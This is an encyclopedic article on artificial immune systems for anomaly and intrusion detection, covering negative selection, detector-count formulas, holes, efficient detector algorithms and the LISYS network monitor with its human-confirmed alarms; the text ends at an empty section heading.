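# Artificial immune systems: anomaly detection, automated response and human control

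## Immune systems as a model for computing

An artificial immune system is an algorithm, or several cooperating algorithms, that imitates part of how the vertebrate immune system recognises, attacks and keeps a record of foreign material. Researchers have applied such systems to pattern recognition, optimisation, data analysis and robotics. Since 1994 their main use has been anomaly detection, which means detecting that a file has changed, that a computer is making connections it does not usually make, or that a machine is running oddly. The designer supplies a record of normal operation, and the system reports departures from it.

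Interest in biological models grew out of dissatisfaction with computer security. In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) wrote that conventional practice assumes that someone can specify a correct security policy, that programmers can implement it without error and that administrators can configure the system properly. They argued that all three assumptions fail in practice because vendors, administrators and users constantly change the system. The immune system works under similar conditions. Its parts are unreliable and short-lived, and it sometimes makes mistakes, yet it keeps most people alive for seventy years or more.

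### The immunology that the algorithms borrow

The body has several layers of defence. Skin comes first, then conditions such as acidity and temperature that many microbes cannot survive, then the innate immune system, whose scavenger cells ingest debris and invaders. Most of the algorithms copy the last layer, the adaptive immune system, which changes over an individual's lifetime.

The main cells of the adaptive immune system are lymphocytes, white blood cells that circulate through the blood and lymph. Each lymphocyte carries hundreds of thousands of identical receptors, surface molecules that bind to other molecules with a complementary shape. An antigen is a molecule that a receptor binds to, and affinity is the strength of the bond. The match need not be exact, so one receptor can bind to a family of similar shapes.

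Approximate binding matters because the immune system has so many patterns to recognise. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) cites an estimate that it must be able to detect as many as 10¹⁶ patterns, with only about 10⁵ genes to build the whole body (later counts of human genes are lower). To produce varied receptors, a developing immune cell randomly picks one gene segment from each of several libraries and joins the segments into a receptor gene. With *l* libraries of *c* segments each, *c*ˡ different receptors are possible, so five libraries of ten segments would give 100,000 receptors from fifty segments.

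Because receptors are assembled at random, some will fit the body's own proteins. T cells are lymphocytes that mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. The thymus displays most of the body's proteins, and an immature T cell that binds to any of them dies. The survivors leave to circulate through the body. This process is called negative selection, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg proposed it in 1959. Only about 2% of the immature T cells that enter the thymus mature, according to Forrest and her co-authors, though nobody knew how much of the loss was due to negative selection.

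B cells mature in the bone marrow and improve after they leave it. When a B cell binds an antigen, it divides, and its copies carry receptor mutations at an unusually high rate. Copies with higher affinity, meaning that they bind the antigen more strongly, divide more and mutate less, so good receptors change less than poor ones. The immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet called this process of selection and copying clonal selection. After the infection is over, some of the best-fitting cells persist as memory cells. A first infection may take several weeks to clear, but a second by the same microbe usually ends before symptoms appear. Because binding is approximate, memory also covers close relatives of the original microbe, which is why vaccination with a harmless form protects against a dangerous one.

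The thymus does not display every protein in the body, so some T cells that react to the body's own tissue escape. As a second safeguard, a T cell needs two signals to become active. It receives the first when it binds its target. The second, called costimulation, comes from another cell, usually where tissue has been damaged. A T cell that receives only the first signal dies, so a self-reactive cell in healthy tissue tends not to last long.

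This account rests on the distinction between self (the body's own material) and nonself (everything foreign), which immunologists have long known has exceptions. *Artificial Immune Systems* (Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, 2010) lists them: the gut hosts colonies of foreign bacteria that provoke no response, what counts as self changes during pregnancy, allergies are reactions to harmless particles such as pollen, and in autoimmune disease the immune system attacks its host. Danger theory, which Polly Matzinger put forward in 1994, holds that the immune system responds to damage rather than foreignness. The same problem arises in computing, where a mechanism that detects whether something is foreign may reveal little about whether it is harmful.

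### Three design choices

Greensmith and her co-authors pointed out that artificial immune systems, unlike genetic algorithms, do not all descend from one archetype. Different algorithms copy different immune cells, but they are built in the same way. In *Artificial immune systems as a novel soft computing paradigm*, de Castro and Timmis (2003) reduced the design to three decisions: how to represent the items and the artificial cells, how to measure the affinity between them, and which immune process changes the population of cells over time.

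The usual representation is a string of *L* numbers or symbols, which is a point in an *L*-dimensional "shape-space", an idea that Perelson and Oster introduced into theoretical immunology in 1979. Affinity is then a function of the distance between two strings *a* and *b*. For numerical data the designer may use the Euclidean distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², or the Manhattan distance, Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|. For strings of bits, the Hamming distance counts the positions in which the two differ. Some designers treat more differences as a better fit, following the chemistry, where complementary shapes bind, while others treat more agreement as a better fit. For the third decision, the main options are negative selection, clonal selection and immune networks, in which the artificial cells also stimulate and suppress one another.

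*Immunity by Design*, by Hofmeyr and Forrest, describes a system that monitored a local network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico and judged each connection. It identified a connection by its source address, destination address and service, such as (20.20.20.5, 31.14.21.37, ftp), where ftp is a protocol for transferring files. It encoded these as a 49-bit string, whereas two full internet addresses and a port number would take 80 bits. The encoding saved some space by grouping unassigned ports, and presumably more because at least one end of every connection was inside the local network and needed only a short label.

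They measured affinity by r-contiguous matching, under which two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. For example, the detector 0110100101 agrees with the ten-bit item 1110111101 in seven positions, four of them in a row, so it matches when *r* is 4. The detector 0100110100 agrees with the same item in six positions, but never in more than three in a row, so it does not match. A larger *r* makes each detector more specific, so the system needs more detectors to cover the same strings. In the New Mexico experiments, *r* was 12.

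The program uses negative selection. It creates a random 49-bit detector and compares it with the connections on the network for a trial period. If the ftp connection above is routine, it will probably occur during this period, and the program will delete any new detector that matches it in 12 adjacent bits. If the connection doesn't occur during the trial, such a detector can survive, and it will register a match if the connection appears later.

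The first of these choices limits what the system can detect. The 49 bits record which machines connected and by what service, but not what passed between them. An intruder who uses a stolen password to connect from the owner's usual machine to the usual server produces the same string as the owner, so no setting of *r* or number of detectors will separate the two.

### Self, nonself and the two kinds of error

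Hofmeyr and Forrest (2000), in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, described the general problem in terms of sets. All strings of a given length form a universe, *U*, which is divided into two non-overlapping sets, self (*S*) and nonself (*N*). A detector is a stored pattern that signals an anomaly when it matches an observed item. A false positive occurs when the system reports a normal item as anomalous, which is the counterpart of an autoimmune reaction. A false negative occurs when the system fails to report an anomalous item, as when an infection gets past the body's defences. If the same string can represent both normal and hostile activity, as with the stolen password, the two sets overlap and some errors are unavoidable.

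Hofmeyr and Forrest use the word "nonself" in two senses. In their discussion of biology, it means harmful pathogens, and harmless substances count as self. In their network system, self is the set of connections that occur frequently over a long period, and nonself is every other connection, whether harmful or merely new. The software uses the second definition because a program can measure frequency but has no comparable way to measure harm. As a result, a new employee's first connection to the file server counts as nonself even though it is harmless.

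The two sets also differ greatly in size. Forty-nine bits allow 2⁴⁹ strings, about 560 trillion, but fifty days of normal traffic on the New Mexico network contained only 3,900 distinct ones. The researchers had first filtered out web and file-transfer servers, because the computers these servers communicate with change too often to give a stable picture of normal traffic.

### Learning from normal examples only

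Anomaly detection trains on normal data partly because any working system produces normal examples continuously. Attacks are comparatively rare, and there are no examples of an attack that nobody has yet devised. T cells likewise mature among the body's own antigens, because a barrier keeps foreign antigens out of the thymus.

A second system from the New Mexico group shows the principle at its simplest. Forrest and her co-authors recorded the system calls of a running program, that is, the requests it makes to the operating system, and stored every short sequence that occurred. Suppose a normal run consists of the seven calls *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap*. A window three calls wide, moved along one call at a time, gives five sequences, four of them distinct, and these four make up the database of normal behaviour. Now replace the second *read* with *mmap*. Two of the five sequences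 in the altered run do not appear in the database, a mismatch rate of 40%. The program never saw an attack during training. (Here it stores the normal patterns themselves; negative selection stores patterns that fit everything else.)

The method assumes that normal activity is frequent during training and hostile activity is rare. If an intruder is active during training, the system learns to accept the intruder's behaviour. The method also assumes that training lasted long enough, which is hard to know. For a Unix printing program, the group's database grew from 171 sequences after one month to 354 after four, mostly because of network errors under heavy load. The added sequences were all legitimate, but they would have counted as mismatches against the first month's database.

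Signature detection instead compares activity with stored descriptions of known attacks. Most network intrusion detectors of the 1990s worked this way, using descriptions written by human experts. A matching signature identifies the attack, whereas an anomaly alarm shows only that something unfamiliar has happened, and someone still has to find out what. But signatures are useless against novel attacks, and Forrest and her co-authors compared a defence built on them to an immune system that protects only against diseases its owner has been vaccinated against. Memory cells suggest a way to combine the two methods, because a detector that has caught something once can afterwards serve as a signature that no expert had to write.

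The group made an early design decision to tolerate false negatives more readily than false positives, reasoning that another layer of defence might catch what one layer missed. That reasoning holds only if there are other layers and they do not all miss the same things.

### Origins, and the border with immunology

The field grew out of mathematical immunology. In 1986 Farmer, Packard and Perelson published a model of antibodies that recognise one another as well as foreign antigens. The model represented molecules as bit strings, and they noted its similarity to machine learning. Bersini and Varela developed the network idea for adaptive problem-solving in 1990. The field turned to computer security in 1994, when Kephart proposed an architecture for protecting networked computers against viruses, and Forrest, Perelson, Allen and Cherukuri published "Self–Nonself Discrimination in a Computer",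 which used negative selection to detect modified files. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji called the Forrest paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. Its bit strings came from earlier modelling of real immune responses by Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist, and Alan Perelson, an immunologist.

Computational immunology and artificial immune systems share many equations but have different purposes. Computational immunology simulates immune responses to understand them, so its simulations must match laboratory findings. An artificial immune system performs a task in computing or engineering, and its designers may discard any biology that does not help. However, an algorithm's resemblance to the immune system is no evidence that it works. *Towards a Conceptual Framework for Artificial Immune Systems* objected to "reasoning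 by metaphor", in which a weak analogy is the only support for an algorithm that nobody has analysed in its own right. In *Representation in the (Artificial) Immune System*, McEwan and Hart (2009) complained that notions such as life-long learning had long inspired the field but still largely lacked operational definitions. Both criticisms came from people working on artificial immune systems.

### The properties that designers hoped to copy

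In 1997, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest gave the fullest early statement of the analogy's purpose in a list of eleven principles.

| Principle | In the body | For a computer system |
|---|---|---|
| Distributability | Lymphocytes detect infection locally | No single point of failure |
| Multiple layers | Several different mechanisms combine | One breach does not defeat the whole defence |
| Diversity | Each individual's immune system differs | A weakness in one machine need not exist in the next |
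| Disposability | The body can replace any cell | Processes can end and start again |
| Automated response and self-repair | The body clears infections and regenerates cells unaided | Machines handle most security problems themselves |
| No secure layer | Lymphocytes protect against compromised lymphocytes | Components monitor one another |
| Dynamically changing coverage | The stock of receptors turns over constantly | A changing sample of detectors covers more over time |
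| Identity via behaviour | Cells display fragments of their proteins | Patterns of system calls identify a program |
| Anomaly detection | The body reacts to microbes it has never met | The system can notice new kinds of intrusion |
| Imperfect detection | Less specific receptors cover more, less efficiently | Designers can trade precision for breadth |
| The numbers game | Lymphocytes multiply as pathogens do | Defences can multiply as viruses and attack scripts do |

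Most of the list can be reduced to five properties: distribution, diversity, tolerance of errors, adaptation and autonomy. The first two are ordinary good engineering, and the 1997 paper acknowledged that neither layered nor distributed security was a new idea. Autonomy is more awkward. Hofmeyr and Forrest wrote that "there is no way of imposing outside control" on the natural immune system, and they counted this among its strengths. The 1997 paper described "such a degree of independence" in computers as neither expected nor necessarily wanted, but predicted that faster networks would make automatic handling of most security problems increasingly important.

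Somayaji and his co-authors also described the limits of the analogy. An immune system serves survival, whereas computer security must also protect secrets, and nothing in the body corresponds to confidentiality. Tolerance of errors is also harder to transfer than it appears in the table. The body can tolerate mistakes because each action is tiny. A wrongly killed cell is one among trillions, and another replaces it. One architecture they sketched treats every computer on a network as a cell, which the defence may isolate, reboot or shut down when it behaves abnormally. They noted that this requires most of the computers to be more or less interchangeable, since otherwise the network could not do without any of them.

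## Negative selection: making detectors for whatever is not normal

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) proposed protecting a file by storing a set of strings, called detectors, that match nothing in it. Any later match would be evidence that the file had changed. Matching is approximate, so one detector covers many strings. This makes the method feasible even though, as they admitted, it looks unpromising, since a file contains only a tiny part of all possible strings and the detectors have to cover nearly everything else.

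### The 1994 algorithm

The program first cuts the protected data into strings of equal length, which make up self. In the paper's smallest example, the data are the sixteen bits 1011011100110000, which give four self strings: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The program then generates random strings of the same length as candidate detectors and compares each one with every self string. It uses r-contiguous matching with *r* = 2, so two strings match if they agree in at least two adjacent positions. The candidate 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, and 1100 agrees with it in the last two, so the program discards both. The candidate 1101 doesn't match any self string, so it becomes a detector. The program repeats this process until it has enough detectors.

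The program monitors the data by comparing each string with the detectors. If someone changes the last string from 0000 to 0100, it matches the detector 1101 in the second and third positions, and the program reports a change. Unchanged data never sets off an alarm, because every detector has already been checked against every self string and matched none. This holds only if the record of self is complete, as it is for a file but not for a few weeks of network traffic.

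By design, the program keeps no record of the order of the strings and looks only for strings that should not be there, so it cannot detect a deletion. A virus assembled entirely from the host program's own segments would also go undetected. Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, and suggested using a different string length at each site as protection. Longer strings preserve more of the original order. In *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) estimated how much information is lost when a 3.2-megabyte program file, the text editor Emacs, is cut into strings. The loss shrank steadily as the strings grew longer, with little further gain beyond 64 bits.

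A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, already reveals changes and takes very little computation. D'haeseleer and his co-authors argued that a checksum is the special case of negative selection with one self string and one detector. Using many of each lets the program locate the change, check a small part of the data at a time and divide the work among several machines. They conceded that a more conventional method might be better where every string has to be checked against every detector.

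### How many detectors, and how many candidates

Three formulas predict the cost. Let *m* be the number of symbols in the alphabet (2 for bits), *l* the length of the strings and *p* the probability that two random strings match. Then

*p* ≈ *m*⁻ʳ[(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1]

The factor *m*⁻ʳ is the chance that two strings agree in *r* given positions. A run of agreement may start at the first position or at any of *l* − *r* later ones. If it starts later, the position just before it must disagree, which happens with probability (*m* − 1)/*m*.

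A random new string escapes all *d* detectors with probability (1 − *p*)ᵈ. If *f* is the miss rate that the designer will accept, the number of detectors is

*d* ≈ −ln *f* / *p*

A random candidate survives comparison with *s* self strings with probability (1 − *p*)ˢ, so the program has to generate

*c* = *d* / (1 − *p*)ˢ

candidates. Most of the 1994 experiments used 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, the length of one byte. The approximation gives a match probability of 13/256, or 0.0508, and the exact value is 0.0502. For a target miss rate of 0.1, *d* is 2.303/0.0502, which rounds up to 46 detectors. With 128 self strings only about one candidate in 730 survives, so 46 detectors take about 33,600 candidates.

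Forrest and colleagues ran this case 1,000 times on random self strings, each time replacing one of the strings with another random string. They needed 34,915 candidates on average, close to the prediction, but the detectors missed 15.7% of the changes, compared with the 9.4% that the formula predicted for 46 detectors. With only 8 self strings, the miss rate had been 8.5%. D’haeseleer and colleagues later explained that the formula treats the detectors as independent, but that fewer valid detectors remain as the number of self strings grows, and those that remain overlap.

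The paper's main argument for the method was that many sites can share the work. Suppose 100 machines hold one detector each. Each machine has to generate about 730 candidates (the paper gives 269, which does not follow from its own formula) and on its own would miss 95% of random changes. If the same change appears on all 100 machines and their detectors are independent, all of them miss it only 0.6% of the time. This helps detect a virus that spreads through a network, but does little for a single machine that an intruder has targeted.

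The choice of *r* has a large effect on the cost. For 128 self strings of 32 bits and a target miss rate of 0.1, the formulas give these figures:

| *r* | Match probability | Detectors | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0502 | 46 | 33,600 |
| 9 | 0.0244 | 95 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 0.0117 | 197 | 890 |
| 11 | 0.0056 | 410 | 840 |
| 12 | 0.0027 | 856 | 1,200 |

The number of candidates is lowest when *p* is about 1/*s*, here between *r* = 10 and *r* = 11. Adjusting *r* in this way as the data grow can avoid an exponential rise in candidates, but the number of detectors and the time to check each string then rise in proportion to the size of self.

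Forrest and colleagues concluded that 46 detectors could protect a data set of any size, because their formula for the number of detectors, *d*, does not contain the number of self strings, *s*. D'haeseleer (1996), in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, showed that this cannot be right in general. Anyone with a perfect set of detectors could test every possible string against it and recover self exactly, so the detectors must contain as much information as self does. Accepting some misses lowers the requirement, but random binary strings of length *l* still need at least *s* · log₂(1/*f*) / *l* detectors, where *f* is the miss rate. With 32-bit strings, 46 detectors can hold the miss rate to 10% for at most about 440 self strings. A file of a million bits needs at least 3,245 detectors at the same string length and miss rate. Real data are more regular than random strings and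 may need fewer.

### Tests on programs and a virus

The best-known result of the 1994 paper comes from a test on TIMID, a real virus that infects small DOS programs by changing their first five bytes and appending 300 bytes of its own code. Forrest and colleagues made detectors for the program more.com, which gave 655 self strings of 32 bits, then let the virus infect the file and checked it. With *r* = 9 and 100 trials for each setting, two detectors missed 27% of infections, five missed 11%, eight missed 1% and ten missed none. Getting the ten detectors required generating about 7,300 candidates. With *r* = 10, 25 detectors were needed to miss none, but getting them required only about 1,000 candidates.

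For 655 random self strings and *r* = 9, the formula predicts about 11 million candidates for each valid detector, but the experiment needed only about 700. The paper's explanation was that programs are not random. Compiled code repeats itself, so its strings resemble one another and rule out fewer candidates.

The miss rate is low partly because an infection adds about 76 new strings and the detectors need to catch only one. If those strings had been random and independent, two detectors would have missed about 2% of infections instead of 27%. Viral code is also machine code, so it probably lies closer to self than a random string does. In a harder test, the group encoded each instruction in a program as one of 104 symbols and then changed a single instruction. Fifty detectors missed this change 62% of the time, and a hundred missed it 24%.

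### Holes

Adding detectors does not always help, because some nonself strings, called holes, match no valid detector. The four self strings from the first example produce holes when *r* = 2. A valid detector then cannot share an adjacent pair of bits with any self string at the same position. The self strings begin with 10, 01 or 00, so a detector must begin with 11. Their middle pairs are 01, 11 and 00, so its middle pair must be 10. They end in 11 or 00, so a detector whose third bit is 0 must end in 01. The only valid detector is 1101.

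Of the sixteen four-bit strings, twelve are nonself. The detector 1101 matches eight of these: 0001, 0100, 0101, 1001, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The other four, 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010, are holes. If a fault changes a self string into 1000, this system will never report it, however long it searches for detectors.

The string 1000 is a hole for the usual reason. The self strings 1011 and 0000 both have 0 as their second bit, and switching from the first string to the second at that bit produces the crossover 1000. Every adjacent pair of bits in 1000 also occurs in the same position in one of the two self strings, so any detector that matches 1000 must match a self string too. In general, two self strings that agree in *r* − 1 adjacent positions can produce two such crossovers, and each is a hole unless it belongs to self.

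D'haeseleer proved that holes can occur not only with r-contiguous matching but with any rule under which every detector matches the same number of strings. Under such a rule, any string *h* can be made a hole by adding to self, for each detector that matches *h*, another string that the detector matches. This invalidates every detector for *h*. The construction needs at most a fraction *p* of all possible strings, which is still an enormous self set for 32-bit strings, but far smaller sets produce holes in practice. For 250 random self strings of 32 bits, D'haeseleer counted about 2,600 holes with *r* = 11 and 518 million with *r* = 8. With *r* = 8, even the complete set of valid detectors would miss 12% of nonself strings.

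Holes also weaken the argument for spreading detectors over many machines. If all the machines use the same matching rule, they have the same holes, and a string that falls into one goes undetected on every machine. D'haeseleer proposed varying the representation, for example by having each site rearrange the bits in its own way before matching. LISYS, the New Mexico group's network monitor, later used such permutations. Suppose a second site moves the last two bits of every string to the front. The self strings become 1110, 1101, 1100 and 0000, and the only valid detector is 1011. The four holes of the first site become 1000, 1001, 0010 and 1010, and the new detector matches all of them. The second site has four holes of its own, 0001, 0100, 0101 and 1001 in the original order, and the first site catches all four. The two sites, with one detector each, therefore cover all twelve nonself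 strings. Full coverage is not guaranteed in larger systems, because the holes of different sites may overlap.

Another remedy is to give each detector its own value of *r*, so that very specific detectors can fill the gaps that general ones leave. Balthrop and colleagues introduced a third, r-chunk detectors, which specify only *r* adjacent positions and leave the rest open. In the four-bit example, "10 in the last two positions" is a valid r-chunk detector because no self string ends in 10. It catches 0010, 0110 and 1010, and the only remaining hole is 1000.

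Whether holes are harmful depends on the application. Holes lie close to self, so they may help a system that monitors a running program's behaviour by letting it ignore small and probably harmless variations. They are a problem in virus detection because viral code is more likely than a random string to fall into one.

### The cost of generating detectors

The 1994 algorithm finds detectors by trial and error, and for a fixed *r* the number of trials rises exponentially with the size of self. Doubling self from 128 to 256 strings raises the number of candidates tested per detector from 730 to about 530,000. The thymus also discards most of its candidates, but it tests them in parallel.

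In 1996 D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman published two algorithms that build valid detectors directly. The simpler one first counts all the possible detectors. In the four-bit example it starts at the right-hand end, where the pairs 01 and 10 are permitted because no self string ends in them. It then moves one position to the left, where the only permitted pair, 10, can continue with 01 but not with 00, which gives one way to finish. At the left-hand end the only permitted pair is 11, which can continue with 10, so the total is one detector, 1101. With larger data the total may run into millions. The program picks a random number up to that total and uses the stored counts to reconstruct the detector with that number, so it never has to discard a candidate. A similar count gives the exact number of holes, so a designer can reject a poor choice of *r* before making any detectors.

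For fixed *l* and *r*, the running time grows only linearly with the number of self strings and detectors. But the table of counts grows exponentially with *r*, because it has an entry for each of the 2ʳ possible patterns at each position. The second algorithm, called greedy, uses similar tables to choose each new detector so that it covers as many still uncovered strings as possible. On random data it needed between 8% and 41% fewer detectors than the formula predicts for independent ones, but it is slower because it has to update its tables after every choice.

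With the simpler algorithm, the group could generate up to five million detectors for the Emacs file, which contains about a million self strings, using values of *r* from 16 to 19. Between 30,000 and 120,000 detectors were enough to catch half of the random nonself strings. As more detectors were added, the miss rate fell more slowly and levelled off above zero because of holes. These algorithms solved the problem of rejected candidates for r-contiguous matching with moderate *r*. They did not remove holes, and they do not work for matching rules whose counts cannot be built up position by position.

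Checking can also take a long time. The Computer Virus Immune System, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, detected up to 89% of infections in its tests, but its developers found that it would need about 1.05 years to scan an 8-gigabyte disk (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008, *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*).

### A failure on network data

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley tested whether the method could handle realistic network data. They used a public set of traffic recorded over 15 to 20 minutes and described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and the number of packets. They divided the range of each numerical field into clusters, so that each detector was a string of 33 digits from 0 to 9. Their experiments used one class of traffic, 192 connections from the local network to outside mail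 servers.

The 1994 formulas predicted that with *r* = 4 the program would need 955 candidates to find 535 detectors, enough for a miss rate of 20%. The program ran for a day without finding any. The first setting that produced detectors in a reasonable time was *r* = 9, at about 70 seconds each, and Kim and Bentley generated up to 1,000 per run. These detected less than 16% of the attacks. The 2008 review, which both of them co-wrote, gives their estimate that a detection rate of 80% would require 600 million detectors, which would take 1,429 years to generate. Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should be used to filter out invalid detectors, and that some other process should produce the good ones.

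The large alphabet explains part of this result. Raising *r* by one roughly halves the match probability with bits, but cuts it to about a tenth with ten symbols, so the step from *r* = 4 to *r* = 9 made each detector about 100,000 times more specific. D'haeseleer and colleagues had warned that a larger alphabet leaves very few usable values of *r*. Balthrop and colleagues criticised both the alphabet and the jump from 4 to 9. Kim and Bentley answered that they had raised *r* step by step and that so many fields and values required a large alphabet. In the review, Kim and colleagues nevertheless accepted as a strong point that the fault might lie in the representation and the matching rule, not in negative selection itself.

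A simple calculation supports Balthrop's side. A string of random digits matches a given connection in four given fields once in 10,000 times. There are 30 places where four adjacent fields can match and 192 connections to compare, so at most 58% of candidates should match any connection, whatever the traffic looks like. At least 42% should have survived, but none did in a day of trying. The ten digits in a field therefore cannot have behaved like ten equally likely symbols. One probable cause is that each digit in a detector stood for a range of values and matched any value within it. If most connections have the same value in a field, several of the ranges may include that value, which makes the effective alphabet much smaller than ten. The study is good evidence that this encoding failed on this traffic, but weaker evidence about what negative selection could do with a better encoding.

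### Classifying without a list of detectors

Timmis, Amos and colleagues summarised the theoretical case against string detectors in *Going Back to our Roots*. If *r* is small, the detectors fit the normal data too loosely. Avoiding this requires an *r* close to the full length of the string, but every generator then known took time exponential in *r*. Timmis and colleagues called the binary version "almost unusable in a real world setting". *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* reached a similar conclusion about network intrusion detection. Exponential growth in *r* does little harm when *r* can stay near the logarithm of the number of self strings, as in the Emacs test, where 2¹⁹ is about half a million. It makes generating detectors impractical if *r* has to approach 32 or 49. By then much of the field had moved on to numerical data. Gupta and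 Dasgupta (2021), in *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade*, date the string-based period to before 2002 and name the computation needed to generate efficient detectors as the main limitation.

A program can avoid this dilemma because it does not have to list its detectors. Elberfeld and Textor showed in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection* that, for both r-chunk and r-contiguous detectors, a program can build a compressed representation of the entire detector set in polynomial time, whatever the self set and the value of *r*.

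A complete set of r-chunk detectors contains every pattern of *r* adjacent symbols that no self string has in that position. An item therefore matches a detector exactly when one of its patterns is missing from self at that position. The program can store the patterns that do occur in self and look up those of each new item. In the four-bit example, it stores 10, 01 and 00 for the first pair, 01, 11 and 00 for the middle pair, and 11 and 00 for the last. The item 0010 is anomalous because it ends in 10, which is not stored for the last pair. The item 1000 passes because its pairs, 10, 00 and 00, are all stored for their positions. For r-contiguous detectors, a missing pattern must also fit into a complete string that matches no self string, so the representation has to keep track of which patterns can.

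This procedure gives the same result as negative selection, but it works by storing normal patterns and reporting anything that contains an unfamiliar one. The New Mexico group's system-call monitor did much the same, except that it did not consider where the patterns occurred. These detectors do not need random generation, which had caused all the heavy computation.

The same approach extends to other types of detector. With a complete detector set, an item counts as anomalous if at least one possible detector matches it but matches nothing in self. A program that can check this for each item does not need to store any detectors. *Negative selection algorithms without generating detectors* proves that an efficient simulation of the complete set exists if and only if an associated decision problem has an efficient solution. This result gives polynomial-time algorithms for many types of detector,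 but if a type's decision problem is hard, its complete set cannot be simulated efficiently. *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, by Elberfeld and Textor, reduced the time to check an item to linear in its length.

These results removed the computational objection to string detectors, but holes remain. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, notes that no set of such detectors can be more sensitive than the compressed set, and in the example even that set does not detect the string 1000. The designer also still has to choose *r* and an encoding that separates normal from abnormal items, and the experiment on mail connections probably went wrong at this step. The first evaluation to use the new algorithms, on 14 data sets, was Textor's *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (2012).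 By then many researchers had already decided that the method was not competitive.

Efficient algorithms also remove two of the advantages that Forrest and colleagues claimed in 1994. They saw the heavy computation needed to generate detectors as partly a benefit, because an intruder who altered a file could not easily generate a new set of detectors to match, but an intruder can run a fast algorithm too. They also relied on chance to give each site a different set of detectors, so that an intruder who learned to evade one site would still face the others. Sites that hold the complete set for the same self data and matching rule have identical detectors, so any differences must come from how each site represents its data.

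## A population of detectors that learns, ages and remembers

One set of detectors can guard a protected file indefinitely, because the file stays the same unless someone alters it. Network traffic, however, changes constantly as people install software, add machines and change their habits. Hofmeyr and Forrest designed ARTIS, a general architecture for an artificial immune system, to handle such changes by continually discarding old detectors and training new ones. LISYS, the New Mexico network monitor, is a version of ARTIS and was the fullest early attempt to combine the immune mechanisms in one program.

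Every computer on the network runs a detection node, which holds 100 detectors and a few settings. The nodes do not communicate with one another, and don't need to, because LISYS was built for a broadcast network, where every computer receives every packet. LISYS examines only the packets that open a connection under TCP, the protocol behind most web, mail and file-transfer traffic. Eight bits of each connection's 49-bit string identify the local computer, 32 give the address of the other computer, one shows which of the two is the server, and eight give the service.

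### The life of one detector

A detector begins as a random string and is immature for its first four days. If it matches even one connection in 12 adjacent bits during this period, called tolerization, the node replaces it with another random string, which starts its own four days. LISYS tests immature detectors against live traffic instead of the stored copy of self that the 1994 algorithm used, so no computer has to store or update a record of normal connections.

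A detector that survives tolerization is mature. Each match then adds one to the detector's match count. When the count reaches ten, the activation threshold, the node raises an alarm and resets the count to zero. The count also decays, falling by one about once a day on average. A port scan, in which an intruder tries one service after another to see which respond, may match the same detector ten times in a minute. A new but harmless connection that someone makes every other day will rarely bring the count to ten, because the count decays faster than the matches add to it.

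The alarm goes by email to a human operator, who has one day to confirm it. This confirmation is the second signal, costimulation. Without it, the node deletes the detector. Hofmeyr (1999) chose this default in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* so that false alarms would require no work from the operator. The design needs this safeguard because a detector is never exposed to all of self during tolerization. In the New Mexico data, the last week of normal traffic contained 137 distinct connections that had not occurred in the previous 43 days. Hofmeyr estimated that it would take about 300 days for every normal connection to appear at least once.

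A detector whose alarm the operator confirms can become a memory detector. If the same connection has activated several detectors on a node, only the one with the longest matching run becomes a memory detector. A memory detector does not age, and it raises an alarm at the first match instead of the tenth. Without a limit, memory detectors would eventually fill the node and leave no room for detectors of new attacks, so the designers capped their number. When a node has reached the cap and a new detector qualifies, the least recently activated memory detector becomes an ordinary mature detector again. In the full ARTIS design, memory detectors also copy themselves to neighbouring nodes, but LISYS did not include this.

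Ordinary mature detectors have a small, constant chance of deletion at every step, which gives them an average life of 14 days. Because new detectors replace them, an intruder who finds a gap in the coverage cannot rely on it staying open. If an attack occurs while a suitable detector is still immature, the match destroys that detector, but a later one may catch the same attack when it recurs. A hostile connection permanently evades detection only if it recurs often enough to eliminate every matching detector before it matures.

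Because detectors are continually replaced, some are always immature and detect nothing. Each of the 100 places on a node holds an immature detector for four days and then a mature one for 14 days on average, so about 4/(4 + 14), or 22%, of the detectors are immature at any time. In the main test the measured share was 23%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. The formula leaves out candidates that fail and have to start again, but they made little difference here, presumably because most of them fail early, on connections that recur constantly.

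### Settings that vary from node to node

Because the threshold applies to each detector separately, an attacker who works from many addresses at once may avoid raising an alarm. The connections differ and may match different detectors, so that no single count reaches ten. LISYS therefore gives each node a sensitivity level, which it subtracts from the threshold of every detector on that node. In the tests, the level rose by 1.5 whenever a detector's match count went from zero to one, and fell by one about every 2.4 hours. If four detectors on a node register their first match within a few minutes, the level reaches 6 and the threshold drops from ten to four. This mechanism is modelled on cytokines, chemicals that immune cells use to alert their neighbours.

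Each node also represents connections in its own way, to reduce the number of holes that all nodes share. ARTIS uses the permutation mask that D'haeseleer had proposed, which reorders the bits, and chooses the order at random for each node.

The main tests used substring hashing, which splits the string into six bytes and a leftover bit, shuffles the bytes and replaces each byte's value with another from a random table. Hofmeyr chose this stronger method after trying plain permutations on random connections between internal machines. The permutations did worse than leaving the strings alone, because they made valid detectors harder to generate and did not remove the holes.

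### The test in New Mexico

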